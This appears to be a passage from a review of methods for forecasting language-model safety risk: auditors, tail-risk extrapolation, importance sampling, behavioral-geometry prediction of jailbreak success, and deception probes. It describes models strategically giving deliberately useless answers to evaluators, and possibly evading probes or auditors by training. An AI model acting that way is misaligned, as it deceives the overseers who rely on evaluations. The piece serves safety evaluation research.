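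*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to audit and judge several versions of GPT-4.1, with 100 audits of up to 30 turns for each of 15 kinds of failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the original model averaged 2.82 and the four retrained versions averaged between 2.91 and 3.04.

These 1,500 audits per version count for far fewer than 1,500 independent trials, because audits for the same kind of failure tend to get similar scores. With k audits in each group and a correlation of c between audits in the same group, the effective number of trials is

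n / [1 + (k − 1)c].

If c were 0.1, the 1,500 audits would be equivalent to about 138 independent ones. On a yes-or-no test with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 2.2% rather than 0.2%. The paper claims only that its filtering method did better than randomly discarding half the training data, not that it did better than using all the data.

An auditor can also make a model look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding agents on serious misuse, argues that existing auditors underestimate risk because they either refuse to play malicious users or fail to get harmful work out of the agent. Invented scenarios can contain inconsistencies that show the model it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore starts each audit from a real, harmless coding session. It describes similar work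 by AISI, which asks models to continue a synthetic record of sabotage, and by Anthropic, which starts some audits from its employees' coding sessions.

An advantage of auditing over prediction is that a new model doesn't have to be fitted to old ones first. But experiments by Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a fixed auditor becomes a weaker attacker relative to the models it tests as they improve. Its results could therefore show steady progress while the risk from the best attackers stayed the same. If developers also run the auditor during training, a model could learn to behave well in the auditor's typical scenarios without behaving better elsewhere.

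### Extrapolating to rarer failures

The 3/n bound treats each response as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in a million and produce no failures in an ordinary test.

They convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. This amounts to assuming that for the riskiest query, −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

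| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In the main test, which covered two Claude models and their base versions, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. These forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and that probability is quick to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, three-quarters of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%.

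Each forecast uses only the model's own responses, so it doesn't depend on the model resembling older ones. But it can fail when attackers change their queries. If a developer trained the model to refuse the riskiest test queries and then reused those queries for the forecast, the forecast would probably be too low.

Sampling is the expensive part. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one response to each. After 10,000 responses to each, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. (The judge's false alarms could account for some of the increase.)

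To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its responses, and correct for the alteration. With k responses xᵢ, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give response xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. For example, if the unsafe model produces 250 harmful responses out of 500, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would usually show no harmful responses at all.

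This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It needs the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on models that don't reason before answering.

They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request. They forecast the worst risk in 70% of the reworded requests fairly well from the other 30%, but paraphrases of the same request could fall in both groups, which made the task easier.

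### Predicting a model's weakness from similar models

Helm and colleagues compare a new model's answers with those of models already tested. They call the resulting map of similarities a "behavioral geometry".

The input is each model's responses to a small set of prompts, called probes. Another program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding. For m probes, the distance between models i and j is

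D = √[(1/m) Σ ‖eᵢ(q) − eⱼ(q)‖²],

where eᵢ(q) is the average embedding of model i's responses to probe q, and the sum runs over the probes. A standard technique places the models on a map, here with eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match D as closely as possible. The method then predicts a new model's attack success rate from its position and the known rates of the other models.

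The researchers had full results for 79 models on 2,622 single-message attacks. In each of 200 random splits, they used 50 models to make predictions for the other 29. The best method combined the map's estimate with one from a simple item response model and one from counting how many probes succeeded as attacks. With five probes, its average error was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the item response model alone.

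They also tried to identify the quarter of models that were easiest to attack. Their score combines the share of these models that a method finds with the share of its picks that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.25. The map combined with the simple count scored 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50.

The map helps mainly with very few probes. Adding it to the simple count reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five probes, 2 points with ten, and 0.3 or less with 50. At the researchers' average price, running all 2,622 attacks on one model would cost less than $2. The saving is worthwhile when a company has thousands of configurations to check or when each response is expensive.

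The attack success rate against Gemma 3 4B ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 different system prompts. Finding the most vulnerable quarter of these configurations was harder here, with a score of 0.62 from five probes and 0.86 from 50.

Harmless probes worked about as well as typical harmful ones, which suggests that the map captures a model's general manner of answering. This is convenient for testers, but a developer could train a model to answer in the style of a safer one without making it equally resistant to attack. The main results counted an attack as successful if the response had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases, so the predictions partly reflect how models word their refusals. A language-model judge gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87.

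The random splits don't answer the most important question, which is how well the method predicts a new generation of models. The 50 models used to predict another could include older or newer models from the same family, but a new generation has only older ones. A model with unusual training could also lack similar models to predict it from. In a separate analysis of 82 models, 67 formed one large group, while three with distinctively low attack success rates, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-5, formed a small separate group. The attacks also weren't adapted to the models, so the method predicts results on a static test, and a determined attacker may get different results.

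### Reading a model's activations

The other methods look only at what a model writes. An activation probe looks at its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing a response. (It has nothing to do with the probe prompts above.) The simplest kind calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is a list of activations and the weights w and b come from training on examples of honest and dishonest statements. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of deception.

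*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* uses these probes to detect harmful-sounding answers that a model has deliberately made useless. It is hard to check whether such an answer is wrong on purpose, so the researchers first told models to give wrong answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, sometimes did so and sometimes answered correctly, and the probes reliably told the two apart. The probes then gave its fake harmful answers scores similar to those for its deliberately wrong mathematics. Among the models tested, the probes were reliable on the larger ones.

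The researchers also altered the model's activations along the direction the probe had found, which changed how dishonestly the model behaved. This is good evidence that the probe detects something involved in the deception, not just a writing style that accompanies it.

An activation probe can correct a judge's count of successful attacks, though it doesn't measure the success rate itself. Suppose 6% of a model's answers are genuinely harmful, another 12% only look harmful, and the judge counts both, for a total of 18%. If the probe catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly dismisses 5% of the genuine answers, the corrected figure is 6.9%. The correction would be less accurate if the probe made more mistakes on a new model, and each new model generally needs its own probe because its activations are arranged differently.

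Once trained, a probe takes little compute to run, but only someone with access to the model's activations can use it. If a developer rewarded the model for low deception scores during training, the model might become more honest, or it might deceive in ways the probe can't detect, and the score would look the same in both cases. Developers who want to use a probe for measurement therefore have good reason to keep it out of the model's training.

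### Deciding where experts should look

| Method | Cost for a new model | Access needed | What it estimates | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Almost nothing | Published scores | Likely safety relative to other models | Weak link between ability and safety |
| Selected questions | Usually 10 to 80 responses | Ordinary use | Score on an existing benchmark | New models may find different questions hard |
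| Stored attacks | One run per attack | Ordinary use | Resistance to known attacks | Misses new attacks |
| Automated auditor | Hundreds of long conversations | Ordinary use | Behaviour in simulated scenarios | Weak attacker or unrealistic scenario |
| Extrapolation | Hundreds of queries, often with many responses each | Many samples, output probabilities or parameters | Riskiest query in a larger set | Attackers change their queries |
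| Behavioral geometry | 5 to 50 responses | Ordinary use, plus other models' results | Success rate of a fixed set of attacks | No similar model to compare with |
| Activation probe | Little, after training | Activations | Whether an answer is deliberately deceptive | Needs retraining, and training can defeat it |

None of these methods can replace skilled attackers, but they can help direct their time. Evaluators could first test every new version of a model, including one with a changed system prompt or a compressed copy, on selected questions and stored attacks. If the results were clearly worse, they would return it to the developers before further testing. Otherwise, automated attackers would search many scenarios, trying each one repeatedly, and experts would start with the scenarios where these attacks succeeded or came close.

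Using cheap tests to choose which scenarios experts check works best when weaknesses cluster, as they seemed to in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. Suppose a model has serious weaknesses in 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and experts have time to check 120. If they chose at random, they would find about six. If cheap tests flag 100 scenarios, including 40 of the weak ones, the experts can check all 100 and find those 40.

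They should use the other 20 checks on random scenarios that the cheap tests passed, to learn how much those tests miss. If all 20 checks find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or roughly 125 of the remaining 900 scenarios. If 100 checks found none, that upper limit would fall to about 27 scenarios. A developer who wants to rely on the cheap tests therefore needs a lot of expert time to check scenarios that look safe.

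Jones and colleagues tested a small version of this planning. They used forecasts to decide whether a fixed budget would uncover more risk if spent on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the risk they uncovered, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts this accurate can help set priorities, but they don't justify skipping the expert tests.

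Testers can add the attacks that experts discover to the stored set and replay them on the next model. They should withhold some of these attacks from the developer, so that the replay includes attacks the model hasn't been trained on.
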